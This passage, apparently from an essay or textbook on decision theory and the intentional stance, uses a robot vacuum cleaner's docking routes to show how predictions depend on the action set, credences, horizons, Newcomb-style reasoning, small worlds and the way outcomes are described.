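| Long way round | 7 | 7 | 7 |
| Check the door first | 9.5 | 6.5 | 8.9 |

The score for checking the door is (0.8 × 9.5) + (0.2 × 6.5) = 8.9, so this owner predicts that the robot will check it. The other owner, whose table has only two rows, predicts that the robot will take the direct route. Both owners use the same credence, the same rule and the same utilities for the two routes.

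The third action also changes how much the observer needs to know about the robot's credence. If *p* is the credence that the door is open, checking is worth 6.5 + 3*p*, which is more than the long way if *p* is above about 0.17 and more than the direct route if *p* is below about 0.93. With only two routes, an observer who couldn't tell whether the credence was 0.6 or 0.8 could not predict the robot's choice, because it flips at 0.7. With three actions, the observer can predict that the robot will check, since checking is the best option at either credence.

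The result of the 1995 infant study by Gergely and colleagues also depended on which actions were available. The ball's goal stayed constant, and removing the obstacle only added a straight path to those available. This change made the infants look longer at the familiar curved path than at the straight one, and infants tend to look longer at what they don't expect. The study included a second group, for whom the obstacle had never been in the way, to guard against the possibility that infants simply like looking at curves.

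The action set in that experiment was easy to agree on because the display held little besides a ball and an obstacle. A robot in a flat could do many more things, and philosophers disagree even about what kind of thing the set should contain.

### Actions that can fail

Hedden (2012), in *Consistency in Choice and Credence*, observes that decision theory is easy to apply to roulette partly because the rules list the permitted bets. Outside such games, someone has to draw up the list. *Options as mentalia* (2026) criticises theories of choice because they usually start from a well-defined set of options without explaining where it came from.

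Pollock argues that the classical rule gives the wrong answer when the possible actions are ordinary physical acts, such as going to the cinema or docking by the direct route, because it assumes that agents can perform any action they choose. He calls this assumption action omnipotence. In his example, someone would enjoy a film more than an evening at home with a book, but can reach the cinema only by bus, and there is a 50% chance of a bus strike. The expected value of going to the film is the average value of what might happen if the person goes. Anyone who goes has found a bus, so the chance of a strike doesn't affect the calculation.

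The same mistake is easy to make with the robot. If the observer labels the first row "dock by the direct route", its value is 10, because a robot that has docked that way must have found the door open. This is higher than the value of checking, so the observer makes the wrong prediction. The value of 8 is correct only if the label means "set off along the direct route", which the robot can do whether or not the door is open.

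Decision analysts usually deal with this by listing attempts as the options. In Pollock's test of the idea, someone will receive ten dollars for wiggling the left index finger in ten minutes, or a hundred dollars for wiggling the right one, which is paralysed now and may not recover in time. If the options are the wiggles themselves, wiggling the right finger is the better choice however unlikely it is to move. If the options are attempts, trying to wiggle the right finger is worth a hundred dollars times the chance that it will move, so it is the better choice only if that chance is above one in ten.

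Pollock once thought that this solved the problem, but he came to think that people can't always try. Someone who has watched a wooden block burn in an incinerator can't even try to paint it red. The belief that the block burned is enough to prevent the attempt, so someone who was tricked into believing this can't try either. However, someone who wrongly thinks that the block is in front of some paint sprayers can try to paint it by throwing the switch. Every decision also comes at least slightly before the action, so nobody can be certain of still being able to try when the time comes. For example, a player in a war game who plans to attack with an aeroplane has to allow for the chance that the enemy will destroy it first.

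His repair is to score each action *A* as follows:

Score(A) = P(can try A) × [EV(try A) − EV(nil | can try A)]

*EV* is the expected value of what happens, and *nil* means doing none of the alternatives. The score is therefore the chance of being able to try *A*, multiplied by the agent's expected gain from trying *A* rather than *nil* in the same circumstances.

The formula uses subtraction because the agent may receive some of the value whatever they do. Pollock imagines a person who will get ten dollars in any case. Action A would add ten more, but there is only a 50% chance of being able to try it. Action B would certainly add one dollar. Multiplying the totals by the chance of trying gives ten dollars for A (half of twenty) and eleven for B, which wrongly ranks B higher. Multiplying only the gains gives five dollars for A and one for B. The condition "can try A" in the last term handles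 a different case. A person with no money has a one-in-a-million chance of winning a twenty-dollar note and considers turning the note round in the air. Anyone able to try this has twenty dollars, but turning the note adds nothing, so the formula correctly scores the action zero.

Pollock admits that the formula looks contrived, but he proves that ranking actions by this score is the same as ranking plans of the form "try A if you can, and otherwise do nothing" by their ordinary expected value. So the classical rule still works if the entries on the list are conditional plans.

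How much this matters for prediction depends on which plans the list includes. Suppose dust often covers the vacuum cleaner's camera, so the robot has only 0.5 credence that it can check the door. If doing nothing would leave it stranded, with a utility of 0, checking scores 0.5 × 8.9 = 4.45 and the direct route, which it can always try, scores 8. The prediction is again the direct route. But if the robot would notice the dust before leaving, it could also plan to check if possible and otherwise take the direct route. That plan scores highest, at (0.5 × 8.9) + (0.5 × 8) = 8.45. Pollock sets plans with a fallback aside in a footnote because his argument doesn't need them, but predicting this robot requires knowing whether it can form them.

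### Decisions and bodily movements

Hedden treats decisions, rather than physical acts, as a person's options. His chapter "Options and the Subjective Ought" concerns what people ought to do given their own beliefs, but he also expects a theory of options to help predict what a rational person will do, so his argument applies to the intentional stance. He requires that a person be able to take each option, believe that they can take it, and have the same options as anyone with the same beliefs and desires.

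Hedden supports the second condition with the case of Jane, a hiker who comes to a raging creek. She could wade across, and crossing would be the best thing to do, but the water is fast and up to mid-thigh, and she seriously doubts that she can make it. Nobody would predict that she will cross. For the third condition, Hedden gives Jane a double who has identical beliefs and desires but can't cross her own creek. If options depended on real abilities, an observer would have to predict that Jane will wade in and that her double will turn around and go home, even though their minds are the same.

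Hedden thinks that only decisions can meet all three conditions. Jane and her double can both decide to cross, even if only one of them would succeed. What a person can decide also seems to depend on what they believe. Hedden takes from Michael Bratman the view that people can make any decision they don't expect to be ineffective. A puzzle by Gregory Kavka supports this. Someone offers a large sum to anybody who decides now to drink a mildly toxic drink in an hour, and will pay whether or not they go on to drink it. A person who expects to back out later seems unable to make the decision, however much they want the money.

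Pollock had already considered treating decisions as the possible actions and rejected the idea, partly because deciding has consequences of its own. His deciding to run for Congress might anger his wife, while running might not, because by then she might be excited about it. He thinks the anger is irrelevant to whether he should run. Hedden thinks his own theory is better for including the bad effects of deciding. For prediction, Hedden seems to be right, since someone who expects a decision to anger his wife may never make it. But Pollock has another objection that is harder for a predictor to ignore. He often decides to go to the grocery store and then doesn't get round to it. An observer who has correctly predicted a decision still has to predict whether the person will carry it out.

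Koon (2020) argues in *Options Must Be External* that even decisions can't meet Hedden's conditions. Anyone, at any moment, could have an exact mental duplicate who is about to be killed by an unseen bus. Every action takes time, even making a decision, so the duplicate can't do anything and has no options. If people with the same mind always have the same options, then nobody ever has any. Hedden accepts that beings who need time to decide fall short of perfect rationality. Koon replies that the problem is that such beings would have no options at all, not that they would be slightly irrational.

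Koon still requires that people be able to do each of their options, but drops the idea that options depend on the mind alone. For Koon, an option specifies what every muscle and mental faculty under the agent's conscious control will do over a short interval. Koon admits that this makes the list of options too long for anyone to write down, but suspects that a complete list of possible decisions would be no shorter.

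The philosophers in this dispute want a single list of actions because they want to know what a person ought to do, but an observer predicting behaviour can use two. Koon points out that if Jane's double wrongly believes she can cross, a theory that lists only her real options predicts that she will go home, when we should expect her to step into the water and fail. The observer needs the actions she believes are open to her to predict what she will attempt, and also needs the actions she can really perform to predict where she ends up. Likewise, if hair has jammed one of the vacuum cleaner's wheels and the robot can't detect it, the owner should expect it to select a route as usual and then turn in circles. The action set in the decision problem is the list the robot selects from, and the jammed wheel affects only what happens after it selects.

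### How finely to describe an action

A careless description of an option can hide the agent's uncertainty about the world. The philosopher Wolfgang Schwarz gives the example of someone who isn't certain that a button is a light switch. This person's option is pressing the button, rather than "turning on the light by pressing the button", because decision theory should also consider what happens if the button does something else. Schwarz thinks Hedden is wrong to say that Richard Jeffrey and David Lewis defined options simply as whatever the agent is able to do. Jeffrey's wording, which Hedden quotes, makes an option something the agent "can be sure is true, if he wishes it to be true".

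The entries on the list must also be mutually exclusive. Koon describes an agent whose worst option is to do one thing and whose best option is to do that thing together with another. The theory then implies that the agent both should and should not do the first thing. The robot's list would have this fault if it contained both "drive to the hall door" and "drive to the hall door and look", since a robot that does the second also does the first.

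Splitting an action into finer versions usually makes no difference to a system that maximises expected utility. If the robot can follow the direct route along the left or right wall, and has no preference between them, both versions score 8 and checking the door still scores highest. But splitting an action does affect a system that picks from its list at random. Such a robot checks the door a third of the time when the list has three actions, and a quarter of the time when the direct route is split in two, although it can do the same things as before.

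"Check the door first" is a short plan in which the robot looks and then chooses a route, and the utilities of 9.5 and 6.5 assume that it will choose well. Hedden would exclude this plan from the list because he thinks that rationality applies only to the decision an agent can make now, not to a sequence of actions. On his view, the option is deciding to look, and its value depends on what the robot will do afterwards. If the robot is programmed to continue through the hall whatever it sees, it will still be stranded whenever the door is blocked. Looking is then worth only 0.8 × 9.5 = 7.6, and the observer should predict that the robot will take the direct route without looking. So before using the third row, the owner needs to know that the robot can act on what it sees.

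Dennett uses the example of a trained mouse to show that a purely physical description can be wrong too. The mouse has learned, for food, to walk four steps to a bar and push it down with its nose. Then someone moves the bar an inch further away. If the training had attached a bodily movement to a stimulus, the mouse should take four steps and jab its nose into the air. Dennett expects it to take a fifth step. He reports no trial of this thought experiment, but few people would expect the jab. "Press the bar" is therefore a better entry in the mouse's list of possible actions than any description of how its legs move.

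A behaviourist could reply that the mouse has learned to produce an effect in the world by making the bar go down. Dennett answers with the example of a man who has apparently learned to press the button under the longer of two pictures. If the man had learned to pick the longer picture, he would be immune to the Müller-Lyer illusion, in which arrowheads make one of two equal lines look longer. He presumably isn't, because he learned to press the button under the picture that looks longer to him. So the observer has to describe the action as it appears to the system.

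### When the constraints do the predicting

Dennett was arguing against B. F. Skinner, who claimed to have found laws linking stimuli to bodily responses without mentioning beliefs or desires. Dennett thought those laws worked because of the apparatus, as in his example of the mathematician strapped into a box. A Skinner box leaves the animal only one suitable movement and almost no room for false beliefs. Anyone who assumes that the rat wants food and knows how the bar works can then predict the movement exactly. But the narrower the set of possible actions, the less this success shows about the rat, since an observer with quite different ideas about its mind would often predict the same bar press.

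The economist Gary Becker gave a mathematical version of this point in 1962. He imagined consumers who spend their whole income on two goods but choose how to divide it at random. In the notation of Peck (2006), in *A Quick Look at Becker's Irrational Consumer*, a consumer spends a random share α of income on the first good. With income *M* and price *p*, the amount bought is α*M*/*p*. Becker assumed that every division is equally likely, so the average share is one half and average demand is:

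Average amount bought = M / (2p)

If each consumer has 12 dollars and the good costs 2 dollars, they buy three units on average. At 3 dollars they buy two. Demand falls as the price rises, as economists expect of rational consumers, even though these consumers have no preferences. Peck shows that their choices don't have to be equally likely either. Average demand slopes downwards as long as the average share of income spent on the good is above zero and below one. It is then identical to the demand of a utility maximiser who always spends that share on the good, so an observer with only the averages couldn't tell the two apart.

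Becker also considered consumers who keep buying whatever they bought before. Calnitsky and Dupuy-Spencer (2013) explain in *The economic consequences of homo economicus* that after a price rise, some of these consumers can still afford their usual purchases and others cannot. Those who cannot have to buy less, so average demand falls in this case too.

All of this concerns averages over many people or many purchases. A single consumer who chooses at random may well buy more after a price rise. Becker's argument can't predict what that person will buy, and for the same reason it is of little help to the owner of one vacuum cleaner.

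Israel Kirzner, another economist, replied in the same year that Becker had not removed purposeful choice from the theory. According to Calnitsky and Dupuy-Spencer, Kirzner accepted that random consumers would respond to a change in price, but objected that Becker had not explained where prices come from or why they move. Kirzner thought explaining this requires people who notice when their plans have failed and make better ones. Langlois (2009), in *Irrational Behavior and Rational Addiction*, puts the objection in terms of firms, arguing that since Becker's consumers take prices as given, somebody on the supply side must presumably be setting them and responding rationally to change.

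Calnitsky and Dupuy-Spencer think later work answers Kirzner. In 1993, Gode and Sunder replaced the human traders in an experimental auction with programs that made random bids and offers within a budget. After a few rounds, prices approached the level that standard theory predicts, much as they had with people. This shows that prices can settle without purposeful traders, at least in that kind of auction. But the experimenters had set the auction's rules and the budget limit, so the result also illustrates how much constraints set by somebody else can help a predictor.

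A study of 2,100 households in the Philippines reminded Langlois of the debate. In households with at least one smoker, buying a mobile phone led to a 32.6% fall in tobacco consumption per adult. The researchers suggest that these households spent the money on phone calls instead. A fixed budget explains why a family with a new expense must cut something, but to explain why they cut tobacco and not rice, an observer needs to know what the family wants.

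Marcus Shera, writing for Econlib, identifies a more general limit, which is that Becker's argument works only when a change removes options. Shera imagines a pedestrian who can either open his wallet for a mugger or keep walking. A rational pedestrian opens the wallet because he expects the mugger to shoot otherwise. The threat changes the consequences of walking on but doesn't remove the option, so a pedestrian who chose at random would walk on just as often with a mugger there as without. Likewise, shutting the hall door doesn't stop the robot from setting off along the direct route, so a robot that chose at random would do so as often as before. To predict that the robot will avoid a shut door, the observer has to attribute to the robot a belief about the door.

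Becker took his result as support for the usual economic theory, since markets would behave as the theory says even if people were irrational. *Of Microfoundations (In Memoriam Gary Becker)* (2018) argues instead that if any way of choosing gives the same market demand, then market demand is no evidence that people maximise utility. It ridicules the argument that the assumption should be kept because it is superfluous.

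Moscati and Tubaro (2009), in *Random behavior and the as-if defense of rational choice theory*, looked at experiments that compare rational and random choice. The as-if defence is the claim that people choose as if they were maximising utility, even though they make no such calculation. In a later version, *Becker random behavior and the as-if defense of rational choice theory*, they surveyed six experiments that used Becker's random consumers as the alternative hypothesis. They conclude that the as-if defence is weak in several senses and has had a bad influence on how researchers design experiments on rational choice. Their comparison suggests that anyone attributing rationality to a robot should ask what a robot choosing at random from the same list would have done.

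### Learning what is on the list

An observer has several ways to find out what a system can choose from. For a game, the rules list the legal moves. A machine's body rules out many actions, so a vacuum cleaner on wheels can't climb over a chair. Its interface can rule out more. A robot whose software accepts only "clean", "pause" and "dock" may have no separate command for inspecting a door. The manual or the program may also show whether the robot plans whole routes or picks each turn as it comes.

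Knowing a system's body lets us list its possible movements more reliably than the things it can achieve with them. Pollock notes that someone who wants to turn on a light can flip the switch, build an elaborate contraption, or train a dog to rub against the switch. He also describes an undersea robot that uses its working arm to move its broken one. An engineer who had listed what each arm can do might easily have left out this use.

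Past behaviour also helps, since a robot that has stopped to look at a door before can presumably do it again. If it has never done so, that is weaker evidence that it can't, because with the utilities in the table, the robot checks only if its credence that the door is open is between about 0.17 and 0.93. If the hall door has always stood open, the robot's credence may never have fallen below 0.93, and an observer could watch it for a year without seeing it check. The owner would learn more by shutting the door on some days and leaving it open on others.

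A system may also be able to perform actions that it never considers. *Options as mentalia* treats options as mental representations, which makes the set finite and limits it to what the agent has the mental capacity to represent. In economists' models of limited attention, the chooser considers only some of the available actions and picks the best of those. If the robot can check the door but doesn't consider doing so, it takes the direct route for an expected utility of 8, even though checking has an expected utility of 8.9. An observer who left checking off the list of possible actions would predict this correctly, unlike one who listed everything the robot could do.

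The smaller set can't be observed directly. When the robot drives past the viewing spot and takes the direct route, it may not have considered checking, or it may have considered it and been more than 93% confident that the door was open. Some models make the set partly observable by assuming that removing an action the chooser wasn't considering does not change what it considers. Suppose the owner disables checking and the robot, which had been taking the direct route, switches to the long way. Under this assumption, the robot must have been considering checking, because removing an action it wasn't considering would not have changed its choice. If it still takes the direct route, the owner hasn't learned whether it was considering checking, because removing an action can leave its choice unchanged whether it had rejected that action or never considered it.

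## Calculating the outcomes of each action

To work out the outcome of each action on the list, the observer needs to know which states matter, what the action leads to in each state, what probability the system assigns to each state, and how far into the future consequences count. Two observers who agree on the robot vacuum cleaner's options can disagree about any of these and so predict different routes.

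### States and outcomes

The vacuum cleaner's table has only two states, "door open" and "door blocked". The observer can leave out many others, because a possibility in which every action leads to the same outcome doesn't affect the choice. For example, a bin in front of the dock would leave the robot stranded whichever way it went. A credence of 0.1 in the bin lowers the expected value of the direct route from 8 to 7.2 and that of the long way from 7 to 6.3, so the robot should still take the direct route. The owner has to consider the bin to predict whether the robot will dock, but not to predict its route.

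A rug on the long way affects the choice, because only that route crosses it. If the robot has a credence of 0.2 that the rug will trap it, the long way is worth 0.8 × 7 = 5.6. The robot will then take the direct route whenever its credence that the door is open is above 0.56, rather than 0.7.

Savage defined a state as a description of the world "leaving no relevant aspect undescribed". *Constructive Decision Theory* (2009) asks which aspects are relevant, and notes that traditional decision theory has come to treat the states as given with the problem. It focuses instead on the language in which the decision maker describes the world. This is useful for predicting robots. If a robot's map can mark a patch of floor only as free or occupied, the robot has no state for a rug that might trap it, even if the danger is obvious to its owner.

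The observer also has to know what each action does in each state. When the robot could check the door first, checking was worth 8.9 because a robot that found the door blocked could still go the long way. If checking instead drains the battery so much that a blocked door leaves the robot stranded, checking is worth only 7.6, the same as for the robot that drove on regardless of what it saw. The observer should then again predict the direct route, which is worth 8.

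This holds only if the robot knows how weak its battery is. If the battery has aged and only the owner has noticed, the robot still values checking at 8.9, so it will check the door, and if the door is blocked, it will run out of charge. Dennett's remark that a prediction depends on the system's misinformation therefore applies to misinformation about the effects of actions as well as about the state of the world.

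The robot may also be unsure what checking would do. *Rationality, decisions and large worlds*, a thesis on the limits of Savage's theory, uses the term "option uncertainty" for cases where the agent cannot assign a single consequence to an action in every state. The observer can often remove this uncertainty by splitting a state, such as "door blocked" into "door blocked, enough charge left" and "door blocked, too little charge left". If the robot thinks these two equally likely, checking is worth (0.8 × 9.5) + (0.1 × 6.5) + (0.1 × 0) = 8.25, and the robot will check after all.

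### The system's own credences

Suppose the two routes are the only options and the robot's credence that the door is open drops to 0.6. The direct route is now worth 6 and the long way is still worth 7, so the observer should predict that the robot will take the long way. This prediction depends on the robot's credence, so it holds even if the owner can see that the door is open.

The observer can't see this number directly and may not be able to infer it from the robot's choices alone, since those also depend on what the robot wants. Following Dennett's rule for attributing beliefs, the observer could start by working out what the robot ought to believe, given what it can perceive and what has happened to it.

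What a system can perceive sometimes settles what credence it should have. A robot whose camera has a clear view of the door should have a credence near 1 or near 0 that the door is open, while one with only a bumper learns nothing about the door until it reaches it. However, a system can store information that isn't available for its decisions. Dennett gives the example of a sheikh who owns the *Encyclopaedia Britannica* but knows no English, and so doesn't possess its information in the sense that matters for predicting what he will do. Similarly, a robot might save pictures of the closed door for its owner's phone without using them to plan its route.

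The robot's history can give different estimates of the probability that the door is open. Suppose the robot has found the door open on eight of its last ten trips, and both failures were among the last five. The plain frequency is 0.8. Laplace's rule of succession, which adds one imaginary success and one imaginary failure to the record, gives 9/12, or 0.75. A robot that counts only its last five trips gets 3/5, or 0.6. A rational robot would take the direct route under either of the first two estimates, but the long way under the third.

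All three methods are reasonable, so it doesn't help much to say that the robot has the credence it ought to have. This supports Stich's complaint that the neighbouring theories don't settle what a system ought to believe. An observer could look up which method the software uses, but would then be relying partly on the design stance.

A system may also fail to draw a conclusion from what it knows. Suppose the robot has logged that the door is always shut on Mondays, and its clock shows that today is Monday. The robot ought to be nearly certain that the door is shut, but if it calculates only a running average over all days, its credence will still be 0.8. Dennett argued that an observer must assume that a system believes what follows from its beliefs, because otherwise the observer can't rule out that it will do something "utterly stupid". For this robot, that assumption leads to the wrong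 prediction.

In a new flat, the robot has no history with the door and may have no single credence about it. *Rationality, decisions and large worlds* calls this ambiguity. If the robot's own credence is only "between 0.6 and 0.8", the expected utility rule can't choose between the two routes, because the choice changes at 0.7.

### How far ahead consequences count

The robot's table only covers what happens until the robot docks or runs out of charge. Suppose the owner has just left for a week, so a stranded robot would miss seven days of cleaning. If those days count, being stranded might have a utility of −10 instead of 0. The direct route then has an expected utility of (0.8 × 10) + (0.2 × −10) = 6, and the observer should predict that the robot will take the long way. The prediction changes only because the robot looks further ahead, since its beliefs about the door and its wish for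 a clean floor are the same as before.

The observer needs to know how far ahead the system looks. Suppose a chess program looks three moves ahead, and taking a certain pawn would lose it the queen on the fifth move. A stronger player who expected the best move would predict that the program will leave the pawn alone, but one who knew how far it searches would predict that it will take the pawn.

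Most chess programs partly make up for a short horizon by giving each position where their search stops a score that stands for the rest of the game. A utility can also cover what happens after the horizon. For example, a utility of 0 for being stranded might already include the missed cleaning, in which case an observer who subtracted more for the missed days would count them twice.

Edward McClennen thought that agents decide for themselves where to stop tracing outcomes. *Risk writ large* (Thoma and Weisberg 2017) quotes him calling whatever lies beyond an agent's horizon "black boxes whose contents, being undescribed, are evaluatively irrelevant". Thoma and Weisberg object that the horizon would then move from one choice to the next. Someone choosing between gambles may treat a million dollars as a final result, but when choosing a bank, the same person cares how much interest the million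 will earn. They suspect that most decision theorists would not accept a theory of rational choice whose advice shifts like this. For prediction, though, the shift may be a fact about people, in which case the observer has to find the horizon separately for each kind of choice.

### Newcomb's problem

In the examples so far, the robot's choice of route was not evidence about whether the door was open. Decision theorists disagree about what to do when an action is evidence about a state but does not affect it. Their standard example is Newcomb's problem, which Robert Nozick first discussed in print in 1969.

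A person faces two boxes. The open box contains 1,000 dollars, and the closed one contains either a million dollars or nothing. The person can take the closed box alone or take both. A predictor has already forecast the choice, and put the million in the closed box only if it forecast that the person would take that box alone. Suppose the predictor is 99% accurate for either choice, and the person's utilities are simply amounts of money.

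Evidential decision theory uses the credence in each state conditional on the action, as in Jeffrey's formula. If the person takes one box, there is a 99% chance that the predictor foresaw this and put the million in it. If the person takes both, there is a 1% chance that the million is there.

One box: (0.99 × 1,000,000) + (0.01 × 0) = 990,000

Two boxes: (0.99 × 1,000) + (0.01 × 1,001,000) = 11,000

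Causal decision theory counts only what the action would bring about. Allan Gibbard and William Harper developed a version in 1978 from a suggestion by Robert Stalnaker. It replaces the conditional credence with the credence that a state would occur if the agent were to perform the action. The predictor has already filled or not filled the closed box, so the choice can't affect what is in it. If *q* is the person's credence that the million is there, the values are:

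One box: 1,000,000*q*

Two boxes: 1,000,000*q* + 1,000

Taking both boxes is therefore worth 1,000 dollars more than taking one, whatever *q* is. As Buchak explains, this result depends on how the person interprets "if I were to take one box". Someone might reason backwards that the predictor would then have foreseen that choice and put the million in the box. David Lewis called this "back-tracking", and causal decision theorists exclude it by holding the past fixed.

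One-boxers argue that people who take one box end up richer, and that rational choices should lead to the results people want. Two-boxers reply that the predictor is rewarding irrationality. The observer has to know which calculation this person will use, but not which side is right, because the two calculations give different predictions for the same beliefs and desires.

Savage's theory has no conditional credences, so its answer depends on how the observer describes the states. If the states are "million in the box" and "box empty", taking both boxes has the higher expected value. If they are "forecast right" and "forecast wrong", with credences of 0.99 and 0.01, the expected values are again 990,000 for taking one box and 11,000 for taking both. The second description breaks Savage's requirement that the states be independent of the actions, since whether the forecast is right depends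 on what the person does. Buchak therefore considers Savage's theory a kind of causal decision theory, provided that the states are suitable.

A household robot could face a similar problem. Suppose the owner guesses each evening which way the robot will go, and often shuts the hall door when they expect it to take the direct route through the hall. The robot's credence that the door is open is 0.8 overall, 0.5 conditional on taking the direct route, and 0.9 conditional on taking the long way. A causal calculation gives the direct route 0.8 × 10 = 8 and the long way 7. An evidential calculation gives the direct route only 0.5 × 10 = 5, so if the robot calculates this way, the observer should predict that it will take the long way.

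Richard Jeffrey later added a condition called ratifiability: an agent should choose an action only if it still looks best on the supposition that the agent has chosen it. In Newcomb's problem, only taking both boxes passes this test. Neither of the robot's routes does. If the robot supposes that it has chosen the direct route, the door is probably not worth the risk, and the long way looks better by 7 to 5. If it supposes that it has chosen the long way, the door is very likely open, and the direct route looks better by 9 to 7. An observer who attributed this condition to the robot therefore could not predict which route it would take.

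The robot's software may show which calculation to use. If the robot compares how often the door was open on the evenings when it took each route, it is calculating evidentially. If it estimates the chance of an open door from all evenings together and then works out what each route would lead to, it is calculating causally.

### Small worlds

Savage's small worlds, such as his omelette table, leave out some of the distinctions between states that a single plan for a whole life would include. As Modica recounts in *Neo-Bayesian Decision Making with Subjective Models* (1991), Savage hoped that a small-world decision would work like this grand-world one in miniature. He proposed a test for this, but found it unsatisfactory because nobody could apply it "without taking the grand world much too seriously".

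A small world can give the wrong answer if it leaves out a difference that affects an action's outcome. Suppose a cable sometimes lies across the hall floor and traps the robot. The robot's credence of 0.8 that the door is open then splits into 0.6 that the door is open and the floor is clear, and 0.2 that the door is open but the cable is there. With the closed door as the third state, the direct route is worth (0.6 × 10) + (0.2 × 0) + (0.2 × 0) = 6, so the long way is better. The two-state table values the direct route at 8 and so wrongly favours it.

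The observer can repair the two-state table without adding a row or a column by entering 7.5 instead of 10 for taking the direct route when the door is open. The answer is then 6 again. The 7.5 is the average of 10 and 0, weighted three to one. Thoma and Weisberg explain that expected utility theory always gives the same result for coarse outcomes as for fine ones, as long as the utility of each coarse outcome is the weighted average of the utilities of the fine outcomes it contains. But to get the average right, someone must already have considered the cable. *Nonlinear Utility Models Arising from Unmodelled Small World Intercorrelations* (1992) likewise argues that Savage's axioms don't by themselves make it optimal to maximise expected utility in a small world.

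Averaging the outcomes that an observer lumps together doesn't give the right value under every choice rule. Thoma and Weisberg examine Buchak's risk-weighted rule, which starts from the worst outcome and adds each improvement multiplied by a weight. In Buchak's main example, the weight is the square of the chance of doing at least that well. A gamble with equal chances of 0, 1 and 2 is then worth 0 + (2/3)² + (1/3)² = 5/9. If an observer lumps the two lower outcomes together and gives the lump its own risk-weighted value of 1/4, the gamble is worth 1/4 + (1/3)² × 7/4 = 4/9. Lumping makes the worst outcome less bad but more likely, and this rule is sensitive to such changes.

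Accounting for what may happen after an agent receives a prize can reverse a prediction. Thoma and Weisberg compare a guaranteed million dollars with a gamble that has a 10% chance of five million, an 89% chance of one million and a 1% chance of nothing. Five million has a utility of 2, one million has 1 and nothing has 0. Under Buchak's example rule, the guaranteed million scores 1 and the gamble 0.9901, so the agent takes the million. But a person who receives a million dollars may still fall ill or lose the money in a lawsuit. Thoma and Weisberg represent the rest of life by replacing each outcome's utility with a bell curve of possible utilities, centred on the original value with a standard deviation of 0.2. The million then scores about 0.887 and the gamble about 0.900, so the agent gambles.

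An observer needs the small world that the system uses when it acts, which may change as the system thinks. *Defeasible Decisions* (2013) rejects Savage's view that making more considerations explicit cannot alter the choice, and calls such changes "a fact of life". It proposes that agents start with a small model and enlarge it over time. If the vacuum cleaner works this way, it will take the direct route when it has to decide before considering the cable, and the long way when it has another second to think. To predict the route, the observer then needs to know when the vacuum cleaner stops thinking.

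A system's list of states may be incomplete, so something can happen that it did not foresee. *Rationality, decisions and large worlds* calls this state space uncertainty. Modica models a decision maker who suspects that their list is incomplete. Because they don't fully trust the list, they can prefer a good outcome to an action that seems to produce it in every state. If the outcome is bad, they can prefer the action. In the robot's table, the long way leads to slow docking in both states, but a robot that distrusted its own map might still prefer to have its owner carry it slowly to the dock.

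Researchers disagree about how far the theory applies outside a small world. Binmore (2017), in *On the Foundations of Decision Theory*, contrasts Savage, who refused to apply it there, with modern Bayesians, who treat it as the rational way to choose in all circumstances. Shafer (1986), in *Savage Revisited*, regards small worlds as frameworks that people construct. On this view, an expected utility analysis is an argument by analogy that compares a decision with a gambler's choice in a game of chance, and the analogy may be good or bad. It is quite good for a door that the robot has passed hundreds of times, but much worse for the robot's first evening in a new flat, when neither the states nor their probabilities are clear.

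### How finely to describe an outcome

Outcomes described too coarsely can make sensible choices look inconsistent, as in Thoma's coffee and tea example. Suppose the direct route crosses a noisy wooden floor, and the robot is designed to avoid noise at night. Quick docking has a utility of 10 by day but 8 at night. At night, the direct route has an expected utility of 0.8 × 8 = 6.4, so the robot takes the long way. An observer whose table listed "quick docking" without the time of day would wrongly predict the direct route at night too.

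In Amartya Sen's well-known example of this problem, a dinner guest can take the last apple in the fruit basket or take nothing. The guest takes nothing out of politeness, but would have taken an apple if the basket had held two. The guest's choice between an apple and nothing therefore depends on what else is available, which economists call menu dependence.

Suppose a guest refuses the last apple but takes one when there are two. No utilities for "apple" and "nothing" can explain both choices, because the first requires "nothing" to have the higher utility and the second requires "apple" to. The conflict disappears if "taking the last apple" and "taking one of two apples" are treated as different outcomes. *Internal Consistency of Choice* (Sen, 1993) concludes that nobody can tell whether choices are consistent without referring to something outside them, such as the chooser's objectives,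 values or norms. An observer who knows about the guest's manners can predict that the guest will refuse the apple if somebody else takes the other one first.

An observer can explain some menu-dependent choices by a change in credences, without specifying new outcomes. In an example from Luce and Raiffa (1957), a customer orders chicken when the menu offers chicken and steak, but orders steak when it also offers frog's legs. The frog's legs may have raised the customer's credence that the kitchen can cook a good steak. Whether credences or outcomes have changed affects what the observer should predict next. If a friend has already vouched for the cook, this customer should order steak even without frog's legs on the menu. But a friend's assurance that the apples are delicious would not make Sen's guest take the last one.

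### Broome's limit on redescription

The philosopher John Broome worried about how far redescription could go. His example, which Buchak discusses, is a man called Maurice. Given a choice between Rome and mountaineering, Maurice goes to Rome because mountains frighten him. Between home and Rome, he stays home because Rome bores him. But between home and mountaineering, he goes mountaineering to avoid being a coward. His preferences seem to run in a circle, which expected utility theory forbids.

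Maurice can escape the charge by saying that staying at home is a different outcome when it means refusing a mountain. His favourite is then "home instead of Rome", followed by Rome, mountaineering and "home instead of mountaineering", so his preferences are no longer circular. Broome objects that anyone can do this. If every outcome includes the rejected alternative, no outcome appears in two different pairwise choices, so no two such choices can conflict. The ban on circular preferences would then rule nothing out, and an observer could infer nothing about Maurice's next choice from his last one.

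Broome therefore proposed that two outcomes should count as different only if they differ in a way that makes it rational to prefer one to the other. Maurice may distinguish the two ways of staying at home if it is reasonable to care about cowardice, but a difference in the day of the week probably would not justify distinguishing them.

The philosopher James Dreier thought this limit too strict. Mamou (2018), in *Rational Preferences and Reindividuation of Relevant Alternatives in Decision Theory*, reports Dreier's view that Maurice's preferences can be rational as long as he really cares about the difference. Broome accepted that his limit conflicts with David Hume's view that no preference is irrational by itself. The limit can also lead to worse predictions for anyone using the intentional stance. For example, a manufacturer could build a robot that prefers docking on Tuesdays for no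 good reason, and an observer who followed Broome's limit would have to ignore this preference when predicting what the robot will do.

Dreier instead distinguishes outcomes whenever the agent actually prefers one to the other. Philip Pettit distinguishes them when they differ in some property the agent wants or wants to avoid. Either rule can accommodate the robot, but, as Buchak notes, both require the observer to know more about the agent's mind than Broome's rule does. Dreier's rule also relies on preferences the agent can never act on, because nobody can offer Maurice a choice between "home instead of Rome" and "home instead of mountaineering".

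Mamou argues that even this extra information may be about the wrong outcomes. He imagines Mauricette, who makes the same three choices as Maurice for different reasons. She prefers mountaineering to home because she loves skiing, and Rome to mountaineering because she loves the city. But she prefers home to Rome, because going to Rome when she could have stayed at home makes her homesick. Asking her about the two ways of staying at home, as Dreier would ask Maurice, reveals nothing unusual, because the alternative she turns down changes what going to Rome is like for her, not what staying at home is like.

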